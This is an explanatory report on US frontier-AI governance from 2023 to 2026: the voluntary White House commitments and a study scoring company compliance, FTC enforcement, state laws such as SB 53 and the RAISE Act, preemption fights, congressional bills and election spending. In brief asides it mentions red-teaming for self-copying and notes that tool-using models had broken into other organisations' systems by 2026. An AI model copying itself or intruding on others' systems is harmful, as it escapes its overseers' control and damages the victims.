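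Some of the commitments were concrete enough for an outsider to check, such as running a bug-bounty scheme or publishing a report on a new model. The promises to prioritise research and empower safety teams were much vaguer, and the promise to guard weights was specific but almost impossible to check from outside. Fist wanted companies to have some way of proving that they had done enough, because security measures can exist on paper without being good enough to work. The White House created no such mechanism and said only that it would keep reminding companies of their responsibilities.

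The Federal Trade Commission had already treated some broken promises as unfair or deceptive, as Davis Wright Tremaine pointed out, so Denton was not entirely right that nothing backed the pledges. But the vaguer the promise, the harder it would be to show that anyone had broken it.

Another criticism was that the companies had promised things they were already doing. *AI Firms Agree to Voluntary Guidelines*, an article from the time, makes this point about most of the commitments, and WilmerHale noted that many AI companies already practised red-teaming. OpenAI is the clearest case, since Altman had told the Senate in May that the company spent more than six months evaluating GPT-4 before release, with outside red-teamers and tests for dangerous capabilities. Companies also had a strong financial reason to protect weights that cost tens of millions of dollars to train.

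This criticism is mostly correct, but it understates how much a promise can reinforce an existing practice. Once a company has signed a public pledge to test, it can't stop without breaking its word. Pledges may also bring careless companies closer to the standards of careful ones. The Center for AI Safety's *Leading AI Companies Join White House's Voluntary Commitment to Enhance AI Safety*, a statement from a research non-profit, welcomed the commitments as a way for companies to become more accountable "while remaining competitive". That is most plausible when all the close rivals sign, and Fist judged that the first seven signatories included most of the companies able to build frontier systems.

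Victor Menaldo, a political economist at the University of Washington, suspected that the arrangement would favour the companies already involved. He told NPR (2023) that established firms could "kind of game it", while newcomers had no say. A White House official replied that other companies were welcome to join. That only partly answers his concern, because a company that signed in September had little part in writing most of the text. But the commitments created no licence or fee that could keep newcomers out, and the July text placed few duties on a newcomer whose models were below the frontier, even if it signed.

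Supporters conceded a good deal to critics of the commitments. In *Three Reasons the White House AI Commitments Are a Game Changer* (2023), the policy researcher Brandie Nonnecke admitted at the outset that it was easy to call them "too weak, too vague, and too late", with the European Union about to pass a law on the same subject. Scharre called them a valuable first step that had to lead to binding regulation. The administration agreed, so its reply to nearly every critic depended on Congress. On that point, Biden could say in July only that he was pleased the Democratic leaders Chuck Schumer and Hakeem Jeffries, among others, were making AI legislation a priority.

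## Whether the companies kept the 2023 commitments

The White House assigned nobody to check whether the companies kept the commitments, so outsiders had to rely on company documents or ask the companies. The Brennan Center (2025), a policy institute at New York University, asked Amazon's press office in December 2024 for a statement on the company's progress, and a spokeswoman promised an answer the following week. Wang and colleagues made the first systematic check of all 16 companies.

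### How a company earned a point

The team turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions based on phrases from the White House's text, and scored each company on all of them. A company got a point for a question if its own public documents showed that, by 31 December 2024, it had done what the phrase described. Leaks, press reports and outside analysis didn't count, so companies could affect their scores by choosing what to publish.

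The researchers read technical reports, policies, blog posts and model cards (short public descriptions of a model's uses and limits). They then ran an automated search with Perplexity, an AI search engine, and checked the links by hand. For questions about a particular model, they judged the company's flagship, such as OpenAI's o1 or Meta's Llama 3.3.

Two team members separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest. Two people answering yes or no at random would agree about half the time, so many of the questions were evidently hard to judge.

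One indicator covers the promise to run a "robust insider threat detection program", which is meant to stop employees from stealing unreleased model weights. To get the point, a company had to show that it ran such a programme for its own models or AI services. Anthropic got the point because its Responsible Scaling Policy indicated that it had one. Meta scored zero because it had said only that it intended to set one up. The team found no clear sign that Google had a programme covering Gemini, and no evidence of one at OpenAI. IBM, Nvidia and Salesforce sell such security services, but they also scored zero because they didn't clearly say that they protected their own AI in the same way.

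### The scores

The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of 30 points (83.3 percent), followed by Anthropic (80 percent), Google (77 percent), Microsoft (73 percent), Amazon and Meta (67 percent each), and IBM (53 percent). Apple scored lowest, with four points (13 percent).

The six highest-scoring companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier AI safety. They averaged 74 percent, while the other ten companies averaged 41 percent. Membership itself earned a company two points on the indicators for sharing information, but leaving out those two indicators only narrows the gap from about 34 percentage points to 30.

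The seven companies that signed in July 2023 also did better, averaging 69 percent, compared with 45 percent for the eight that signed in September. But Inflection, the only one of the first seven outside the Forum, scored 37 percent. The July group's high average therefore comes entirely from the Forum's members, which are mostly very large companies or specialists in frontier models.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score | Companies at 100% | Companies at 0% |
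|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-made content | 4 | 92% | 14 | 1 |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% | 1 | 0 |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% | 1 | 0 |
| Sharing information | 4 | 53% | 2 | 0 |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% | 2 | 6 |
| Society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% | 0 | 5 |
| Rewarding outsiders who find flaws | 2 | 34% | 3 | 8 |
| Guarding model weights | 3 | 17% | 0 | 11 |

The score for marking AI-made content overstates the companies' compliance, because eight companies whose flagship models don't produce audio or images got full marks by default. The eight whose models do averaged about 84 percent, including a zero for Apple.

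The figure for model weights has the opposite problem. In their summary, Wang and colleagues give an average of 17 percent, with 11 companies at zero. But in their detailed tables, they give Palantir all three points because, as far as they know, it isn't a frontier developer. This raises the average to 23 percent and leaves 10 companies at zero. The overall average of 53 percent includes those points, though they give 52 percent in another version of the abstract. If each company's inapplicable questions are left out, the overall average is about 50 percent.

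These corrections don't change the main finding on security. Even the six Forum members together earned only eight of 18 possible points for guarding model weights, the commitment most closely tied to national security.

Even among the leaders, only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming had covered every danger on the White House's list. The team found no evidence that Amazon or Meta had tested for self-copying or for the effects of tool use. Google's tests left out tool use, and Microsoft's left out self-copying. These gaps were serious because by 2026 models with access to tools had broken into other organisations' systems.

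### What a zero means

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company kept its promise, which doesn't prove that the company broke it. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything about what they had done. Salesforce, for example, said it had run 19 internal red-teaming exercises, but got no point because it didn't show that they covered misuse, societal risks and national security.

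The eight zeros for rewarding outsiders who report flaws are better evidence of inaction than the zeros for protecting model weights. A company has good reason to keep quiet about how it guards its weights, since details could help a thief. But a reward that nobody has heard of attracts no reports, so a company has no such reason to hide one.

The July 2023 wording may also not have required Microsoft to red-team Phi-4, the model on which the team scored the company, or to publish a report on it. Phi-4 is a small model that was probably never more powerful than the industry frontier.

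A point doesn't prove good conduct, because Wang and colleagues deliberately gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other behaviour contradicted them. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. All 16 companies earned a point for belonging to a forum on safety standards because they had joined a consortium set up by the US AI Safety Institute.

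So the scores mostly measure what companies disclosed. That is still worth knowing because one stated aim of the public pledge was to earn people's trust.

### Did the pledges change behaviour?

The study can't show whether the commitments changed what companies did, because it has no scores from before July 2023 and no comparison with companies that didn't sign. Some of the work that earned points is also older than the commitments. Salesforce's point for protecting children is based on a source from 2019, and two of Meta's points on pages from 2022. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first signatories did well because their business practices already fitted the commitments better.

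A better test would compare signatories with similar companies that never signed, before and after July 2023. Even that would be imperfect, because careful companies are probably more willing to sign.

Government access to models is the most plausible example of a real change. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute examine their new models before and after release. No other company earned the point for sharing information with the government. The 2023 promise may have made these agreements easier to reach, but both companies also had commercial and political reasons to maintain good relations with the federal government.

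### Later evidence

Nobody seems to have repeated the study with newer documents. The closest thing to a running measure is the safety index of the Future of Life Institute, the group behind the 2023 pause letter. The institute favours much stricter rules, but a panel of outside experts does the grading. The index's categories overlap with the commitments on testing and reporting but also include subjects the White House left out, such as whether a company has a credible plan for controlling extremely capable AI.

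In the Future of Life Institute's 2024 safety assessment, Anthropic got a C and the other five companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, got a D+ or worse, according to a forum post quoting IEEE Spectrum (*“Future of Life Institute” AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*). By December 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI both had a C+. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Anthropic still had a C+, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C.

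The leading developers therefore did better than in 2024, but they had made little or no visible progress since late 2025. OpenAI fell from C+ to C, but only narrowly missed a C+, which starts at 2.3. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives its score as 2.28. The panel may also expect more as models become more dangerous, in which case a company would have to improve just to keep the same grade.

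The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gave three of nine companies a B- or better for sharing information and the other six a D+ or worse. No company got more than a C+ for assessing risks. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from the Stanford research institute HAI, similarly finds that progress on responsible AI has been uneven and slower than the spread of AI.

The top four companies in July 2026 had all signed the 2023 commitments, and the three that failed (xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) had not. The pledges probably don't explain this pattern, because it did not appear until three years after the signing. In the previous edition, xAI ranked fourth and Meta, which had signed, ranked sixth.

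Safety reports sometimes came late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, calling the release experimental, and published a model card some weeks later, though the 2023 commitments set no deadline. In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, its usual form of safety report, saying that the model was not at the frontier. Because GPT-4.1 was stronger than GPT-4, this broke OpenAI's July 2023 commitment if the text fixed the frontier at its 2023 level, but not if the frontier moves as models improve.

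Axios also reports that, according to the index's reviewers, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development. This did not break any 2023 commitment, but it shows the risk of relying on voluntary promises, which the companies that make them can usually rewrite.

### Can anyone enforce a broken pledge?

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could probably enforce at least the clearer promises under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits deceptive business conduct. A summary by the law firm Reed Smith, *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services*, describes deception as a material representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. "Material" means roughly that it is likely to affect what the consumer does.

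Four days after the 2023 signing, another law firm, Kelley Drye, argued in *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t “Just Voluntary”* that the FTC can act against companies that break the commitments. Senior executives had publicly agreed to the principles at the White House, and some of their companies had repeated them on their own websites. The FTC can act against a company that breaks a promise to consumers, wherever the company made it. It has often done so over voluntary schemes, including in cases against companies that falsely claimed to comply with Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield, two programmes for transferring Europeans' data to the United States. State attorneys general have almost identical powers.

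Kelley Drye argues that careful wording doesn't always protect a company, because the FTC looks at the overall impression a statement gives an ordinary consumer. As a reply to the objection that the commitments are too vague, this is fairly convincing for the promises to test models and report their limitations, which Kelley Drye considered specific enough to enforce at once. It is a weak reply for a promise to "commit generally" to advancing privacy.

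Materiality is another difficulty. Few people choose a chatbot because of how its maker guards against insider threats, so breaking a promise about them might not count as deceiving consumers, even if it endangered national security. Kelley Drye also concedes that most of the FTC's privacy cases ended in settlements, so courts have seldom tested this reasoning.

The penalty for a first offence would probably be mild, too. The FTC usually obtains an order telling the company to stop, and can seek fines if the company disobeys. Its main advantage is that it can demand internal documents, so it could find out whether OpenAI had an insider-threat programme in 2024, which Wang and colleagues could not.

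No regulator appears to have brought a case over a broken 2023 commitment. The FTC's AI cases have mostly concerned ordinary sales claims. For example, Workado advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98 percent accurate, but independent tests found it much less accurate (Inside Privacy, *FTC challenges deceptive artificial intelligence claims*). In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy on AI companies that secretly steer their systems' answers. The policy rests on the theory that consumers reasonably expect a system to aim for truthful and accurate answers (Holland & Knight, 2026). This theory has little to do with the commitments on red-teaming and protecting model weights from theft.

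The AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the FTC to review investigations begun under Biden so that they would not unduly burden AI innovation. Reed Smith's *America's AI Action Plan* predicted that these instructions could change how the FTC polices marketing claims about AI. The instructions also give the FTC a reason to avoid a novel case based on the voluntary agreement that companies made with Biden.

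The incidents of 2026 nevertheless drew FTC scrutiny. On 30 September a senior official confirmed that the agency was investigating possible unfair or deceptive acts by AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Keith (2026) reported the next day, in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, that the FTC had not said whether it had found any violation.

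The FTC later sent OpenAI and Anthropic subpoenas for documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that eight state attorneys general had sued OpenAI the day before under consumer-protection law. Engadget mentions no link between either action and the 2023 commitments. But comparing a company's safeguards with its marketing would raise much the same question as a case about the pledges, which is whether the company did what it told the public.

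### Writing better promises

Wang and colleagues recommend three changes to future commitments.

The promises should be precise, each stating its goal and what evidence would be enough to show that a company had met it. For example, a promise to "empower" a safety team could become a promise that the team can delay a release and that the company will publish the rule giving it that power. But a company that breaks a precise promise is easier to pursue for deception, so its lawyers have good reason to prefer a vague one. A White House that insists on precision may therefore get fewer signatures.

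Commitments should also be targeted at what each company does. It made little sense to ask companies that don't develop models to guard model weights. When the White House obtained separate commitments against AI-made sexual abuse images in 2024, it gave Meta and Microsoft different duties to suit their platforms. Targeting would also help with the scoring problem, since no company would get credit for a duty that didn't apply to it.

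The third recommendation is to let the public verify the promises, for example by having each company report, six months after signing, what it did for each one. Eight signatories had already published or discussed their progress, but they assessed that progress generously. Meta claimed to have met the promise to share information by publishing material about its models, although Wang and colleagues looked for information beyond what was already public. Salesforce counted a bug-bounty programme without specifying that it covered the company's AI systems. Anthropic's web page was more useful because it showed which actions the company thought fulfilled each commitment.

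Publication is least suitable for checking security commitments, because a full account of a company's defences might help an attacker. An outside auditor could inspect the defences privately and publish only whether the company had kept its promise. The Accord provides for external auditors, which at least makes this possible.

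## Binding duties after 2023: enacted, revoked and blocked

The White House meant the 2023 commitments to last until regulation replaced them. More than three years later, Congress has passed no safety law for frontier developers. Biden created one federal duty by executive order, but Trump revoked the order, and the laws that now bind these companies come from the states. Much of the debate has therefore shifted from what developers should be required to do to whether states may impose requirements.

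### A federal duty to report

Executive Order 14110 required companies to tell the federal government about the largest models they were training or planned to train. The requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. Companies had to report their training plans, how they protected the training process, who held the model weights, how they guarded those weights, and the results of their red-teaming. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' locations and computing power.

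Engineers estimate that training a model takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (word fragment) in the training data. A model with a trillion parameters would reach the order's threshold of 10^26 operations after about 17 trillion tokens. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4's training took about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold, so the order probably covered no model on sale when Biden signed it. A cluster that just met the order's separate threshold for computing clusters, 10^20 operations per second, would need nearly 12 days at full speed to train a covered model, or about a month at a more realistic 40 percent of full speed.

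The order only required companies to report. If a company found that its model could help someone build a biological weapon, it had to tell the government, but the order didn't stop it from releasing the model.

Biden had no AI statute to rely on, so he used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. The government can use it to demand information from companies about the country's industrial base, and anyone who wilfully refuses risks a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. The Commerce Department, which was in charge of collecting the reports, proposed a rule in September 2024 to make them quarterly, but had not finalised it when Biden left office.

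In their 2024 platform, Republicans promised to repeal the order because it "hinders AI Innovation". This complaint is weak against the reporting duty, which applied to a handful of companies that had mostly promised to run the tests it covered anyway. It is stronger against the whole order, which gave dozens of agencies instructions that might have led to further rules. Critics also argued that Congress wrote the Defense Production Act to secure supplies for national defence, not to supervise software companies indefinitely, but no court ever ruled on that legal objection.

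Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, along with dozens of other Biden orders. Three days later, in Executive Order 14179, he told officials to find and undo what agencies had done under it. Biden's administration had asked lawmakers to develop their own policies after the order, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. They hadn't, so the reporting duty ended with the order, after less than 15 months.

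### California's veto and California's law

Scott Wiener, then a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote both of California's frontier AI bills. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 and signed SB 53 exactly a year later.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force since 1 January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, and costly modifications of them | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties only for those with annual revenue above $500 million |
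| Harms in view | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage, from weapons, cyberattacks or crimes by an AI | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident |
| Before training | A written safety protocol, protection against theft and a means of full shutdown | Nothing specific to the new model |
| Before release | A risk assessment, and no release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | A published report on the model |
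| Independent audit | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Enforcer | State attorney general | State attorney general |
| Largest fine | 10 percent of the cost of the training computation, then 30 percent for later violations, where there was harm or an imminent threat | $1 million per violation |

SB 1047 and SB 53 differ most when a developer finds that its model is dangerous. SB 1047 would have forbidden the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk, and a court could have decided afterwards that the developer had misjudged the risk. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it, but allows any release that the framework allows.

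The fines differ almost as much. A developer that spent $500 million on computation to train a model could have owed $50 million for a first violation of SB 1047. Under SB 53 it could owe $1 million, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue even for the smallest company subject to all of the law's duties.

Explaining his veto, Newsom wrote that SB 1047 could give the public a "false sense of security" because it covered only the largest and most expensive models. Smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, he argued, and the bill might curb innovation that benefits the public. His other main objection was that the bill's standards didn't depend on how people used a model and were strict even for a large system's most basic functions. But he agreed with Wiener that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting.

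Newsom's first reason is hard to reconcile with SB 53, which he signed a year later. SB 53 has the same threshold of 10^26 operations, so it misses small models too. It also does not account for how people use a model, though this matters less when the duty is to publish documents. His main change of mind was therefore probably about the burden of the duties, not which models to cover. On signing SB 53, he said that California could protect its communities while its AI industry continued to thrive, and that the law "strikes that balance". By then he also had support from an expert group he had convened, led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford and two other academics, which had recommended more transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection in June 2025.

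SB 1047's defenders could reply that this balance leaves out the most important duty, which is to hold back a dangerous model, because a developer under competitive pressure may not do so unless the law requires it. The best objection to that duty is that nobody had much experience judging what counts as an unreasonable risk of an unprecedented disaster. A company could do what seemed sensible and still lose in court, and an open-weight developer might have to answer for what others did with its model. After winning amendments, Anthropic told Newsom that SB 1047's benefits probably outweighed its costs, whereas it endorsed SB 53 outright.

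Unlike the 2023 commitments, SB 53 also makes it an offence for a large developer to break its published framework, so the attorney general doesn't have to show that the broken promise misled consumers. The company can still change the framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. The law therefore holds a company to its current policy but wouldn't by itself have stopped Anthropic from dropping its pledge to pause.

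### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. This version banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to amend it to resemble SB 53. The amended act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee the developers. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

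Hochul presented the law's similarity to California's as an advantage, because companies would face one benchmark in two leading technology states. That is a good reply to the complaint that state laws conflict. This was also the second time that legislators had proposed a ban on unreasonably risky releases and a governor had accepted only disclosure requirements.

Illinois's SB 315 restores another part of SB 1047 by requiring annual independent audits. An auditor with access to internal records can check whether a company follows its published framework. The usual weakness of audits is that companies choose and pay their auditors. Few firms know how to examine a frontier developer, so the early audits may also be superficial.

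### The attempts to override state laws

Congress made the first attempt to stop states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House passed Trump's tax and spending bill with a clause that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws on AI models and automated decisions. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, rewrote the clause as a condition on federal broadband money. Supporters said that 50 sets of rules would slow American companies and help China. Opponents pointed out that the clause would suspend state laws on deepfakes and children's safety without replacing them with federal rules.

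Preemption had more support than the Senate's 99 to 1 vote to remove the clause suggests. Cruz had agreed on a five-year version with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who wanted to protect musicians and children. When she abandoned the deal, the clause was certain to fail, and Cruz himself voted to remove it.

Trump then tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. In Executive Order 14365, signed in December 2025, he told the attorney general to create a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws. He also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from receiving federal broadband programme money left over once networks are built, Broadband Breakfast reports. A president can't override a state statute by executive order, so the administration has to persuade a court that the statute conflicts with the Constitution or federal law, or get the state to drop it in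 exchange for the money.

In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a policy statement. Its theory, which might help in court, is that a law like Colorado's AI Act is "impliedly preempted" wherever it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. Colorado replaced its act before any court had ruled, which suggests that federal pressure may work even without a legal victory. This is weak evidence, though, because Governor Polis had had doubts about the act since he signed it in 2024.

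In a legislative framework on 20 March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", which Trump's order could not achieve. According to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), the White House asked Congress to protect children, keep electricity costs down, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and teach Americans to use AI. That list contains nothing on testing frontier models. EPIC called the framework "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems", while Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), praised it for stressing the urgency of American leadership. Congress has not enacted the framework.

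The best argument for preemption is the practical difficulty of complying with different state laws. Schruers told a panel on 1 December that some states require companies to verify users' ages while others limit the personal information they can collect to do it. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports his argument that such differences cost small businesses most and could drive some services out of a state. Broadband Breakfast reports that the CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted.

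But most of those laws have little to do with frontier safety. A frontier developer deals with a few similar statutes, whose size thresholds exempt small businesses. The argument therefore supports a national rule on age checks much better than it supports overriding SB 53. Doug Fiefia, the Republican author of Utah's failed HB 286, told the same panel that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and leave fraud, deepfakes and children's safety to the states. He objected to freezing state law even for a few years, because "three years is a lifetime in AI". Fiefia plans to reintroduce his bill next session.

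### The bargain in the FRONTIER Act

In June 2026, two members of the House, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, released a draft that would preempt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their bill, the FRONTIER Act, followed in July. It would require developers to report incidents, hire independent auditors and keep assessing their models' safety. In return, states could not add substantive obligations on risk transparency, audits or incident reporting.

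The bill would also give the commerce secretary a much stronger power than any in the state laws. The secretary could suspend a developer's work on a model, or its internal use of the model, on finding "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's survey of pending bills. This power would have covered the incidents of summer 2026, which a rule about releases alone would not have. It would work only if the secretary learned of the danger in time and was willing to stop a leading American company.

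On 19 November, after the Democrats had won both houses, Trahan published an outline that changes the preemption clause from a ceiling to a floor. If federal law required incident reports within three days, a ceiling would override both one state's 15-day deadline and another's one-day deadline, while a floor would leave the one-day deadline in force. Someone would have to decide which state rules protect people more than the federal ones, which is easy for deadlines but much harder when one state requires audits and another requires a shutdown switch.

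Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte has not signed on to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him. This hurts the bill's prospects. The industry stood to gain preemption from the bill, but a floor would impose new federal duties on companies while leaving the stricter state ones in place.

### Senator Warner's bill

Mark Warner of Virginia, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, which would create an AI Safety Board. Developers would have to give the government access to a new model 45 days before releasing it. They would also have to report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if the threat was urgent. The 30-day reporting deadline is twice as long as California's.

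Warner's 45-day period is slightly longer than the six-week delay that Amodei called "very substantial". But it would delay a release by the full 45 days only if the company had no other work left to do on the model. A developer that handed over a nearly finished model and completed its own tests during the period might lose little time.

Warner had proposed a shorter period in an earlier bill, the Secure A.I. Development Act. Developers would have had to give the National Security Agency a model's weights at least 21 days before release, or pay at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed available, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). That minimum is very small for the largest developers, since Anthropic has agreed to pay one supplier up to about a thousand times as much per day for computing power.

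On 29 September Warner asked the Senate to pass the newer bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that fails if any senator objects. Cruz objected, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026). A senator can object without opposing every duty in a bill, because the procedure skips debate and amendment. Cruz also backed a bipartisan bill with Democrat Amy Klobuchar.

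Warner's criticism of that bill explains much of what divided them. He told Reuters in *'I'm not a doomer'* that it was well-intentioned but dealt mostly with disclosing incidents after they happened, and that "we can't wait to have an incident". Reporting rules place little burden on developers and help regulators learn what goes wrong. Access before release might prevent the first disaster, but it can delay a product that turns out to be safe. Warner answered the common objection that restrictions would help China by saying that the United States should cooperate with China and other countries on AI safety, and that the industry would benefit from outside experts.

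The wider talks were also failing. On the day of Cruz's objection, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a joint bill before the election. Warner promised to keep trying, but the Senate had not passed his bill by early December. Unfinished bills lapse when a Congress ends, so he will have to reintroduce it in January.

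Rand Paul of Kentucky, a Republican like Cruz, also blocked a safety bill that month, this one written by another Republican, John Kennedy of Louisiana. Kennedy wanted anyone selling an advanced model in the United States to build in a "kill switch" controlled by the company. He said he was looking for "a balance between innovation and public safety". Paul objected on 16 September, asking whether doctors would need a kill switch in software that checks prescriptions, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). His example is a fair criticism of a broadly worded mandate, but a computation or revenue threshold would resolve most of it. Paul proposed a committee to study superintelligent AI instead, and Kennedy refused because another study could cause more delay.

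On the same day, a coalition of advocacy groups told Senate leaders in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) that voluntary transparency was not enough. The coalition asked for mandatory standards set by the government, compulsory independent audits, and a federal floor that lets states go further. The signatories ranged from the progressive watchdog Public Citizen to the conservative Institute for Family Studies. They granted that American labs lead the world in innovation but said the labs "cannot be trusted with setting the rules".

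### Money for and against regulation

AI companies' executives and investors spent heavily on the 2026 elections through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. Two networks did most of the spending:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal rules that override state laws | Stronger safeguards |
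| Known donors | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; Greg Brockman of OpenAI, $25 million | Dario Amodei of Anthropic, $1 million, and others |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates for Congress who won | 41 of 48, with two races not yet called | 10 of 17 |

NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives the spending totals and results, and *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) gives the sums from Andreessen and Horowitz. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic also gave millions to a non-profit linked to Public First, on condition that the money did not go to elections.

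Stan cites a tracker that counted $79 million of AI super PAC spending across 68 House and Senate seats, well below the two networks' combined total of $117 million. Part of the gap is spending on other offices, such as the $2 million that Leading the Future spent on Florida's new governor. Public First's figure is also self-reported. Both sums are much smaller than the $445 million that Elon Musk spent on the elections.

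The largest fight was over Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act and ran in a Democratic primary for Congress in New York City. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry didn't obviously gain a friendlier member of Congress. Other legislators may still have taken the race as a warning that writing such a law can draw millions of dollars in opposition spending.

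The race also hurt Leading the Future. It mobilised the network's opponents, and Brockman withdrew a second planned donation of $25 million after protests from OpenAI employees. The network then became cautious. Sledge found that by late October only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The biggest gamble by the network's affiliates, $4.8 million for the Republican Darline Graham in South Carolina's Senate race, failed.

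Leading the Future's better win rate is weak evidence of its influence, since many of its candidates were in safe seats and would have won anyway. It also cannot rely on their votes. Byron Donalds, the Florida governor-elect whom it supported, endorsed state AI rules that its funders oppose. Public First helped elect Wiener and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law. But an opponent of regulation needs less from Congress than a supporter does, because it only has to block a bill.

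### After the November elections

Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate when the new Congress meets in January. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so if Democrats hold only 56 seats, a safety law will need at least four Republican votes. Trump can also veto it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes, which is more than the Democrats have.

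The election therefore did more to protect the state laws than to produce a federal one. The National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* expects Congress to be far less likely to preempt the states and advises companies not to pause compliance work in the hope that it will. It expects oversight to come first. House Democrats have already asked five frontier developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them. The request is not binding, but in January the Democrats will be able to issue subpoenas.

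Democrats also have to agree with one another. Maria Cantwell, in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, wants enforceable standards from NIST, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reports. Trahan has drafted a bill to make developers liable for harm their systems cause. Bernie Sanders would ban superintelligence and pause advanced development until a new agency exists. A spokeswoman for Chuck Schumer, whom Senate Democrats re-elected as leader on 1 December, promised comprehensive legislation "while keeping America at the forefront of innovation". That is consistent with any of these proposals except, probably, the ban.

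Some Republicans may cooperate. In November Cruz said he hoped that the parties would find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk", WFTV reports, and the bills from Kennedy and Obernolte show that other Republicans share his interest. But on 4 December the Associated Press found no clear consensus about which ideas could reach a final bill, and lawmakers still disagreed about preemption. New York's RAISE Act will take effect before the new Congress has time to settle either question.

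## Voluntary review and the 2026 Accord

While Congress argued over preemption, the Trump administration made two voluntary arrangements with frontier developers. In June 2026, Trump invited them to let the government examine their most capable models before release. In the September Accord, six companies promised to monitor their models and let outsiders check the monitoring.

### Why officials returned to pre-release review

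Some pre-release review had continued since the Biden administration. OpenAI and Anthropic have let the government test models before deployment since 2024, and many other leading developers agreed to do the same in May 2026, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a civilian body in the Commerce Department, runs those tests. In June, Trump created a new kind of review and gave the security agencies the main role.

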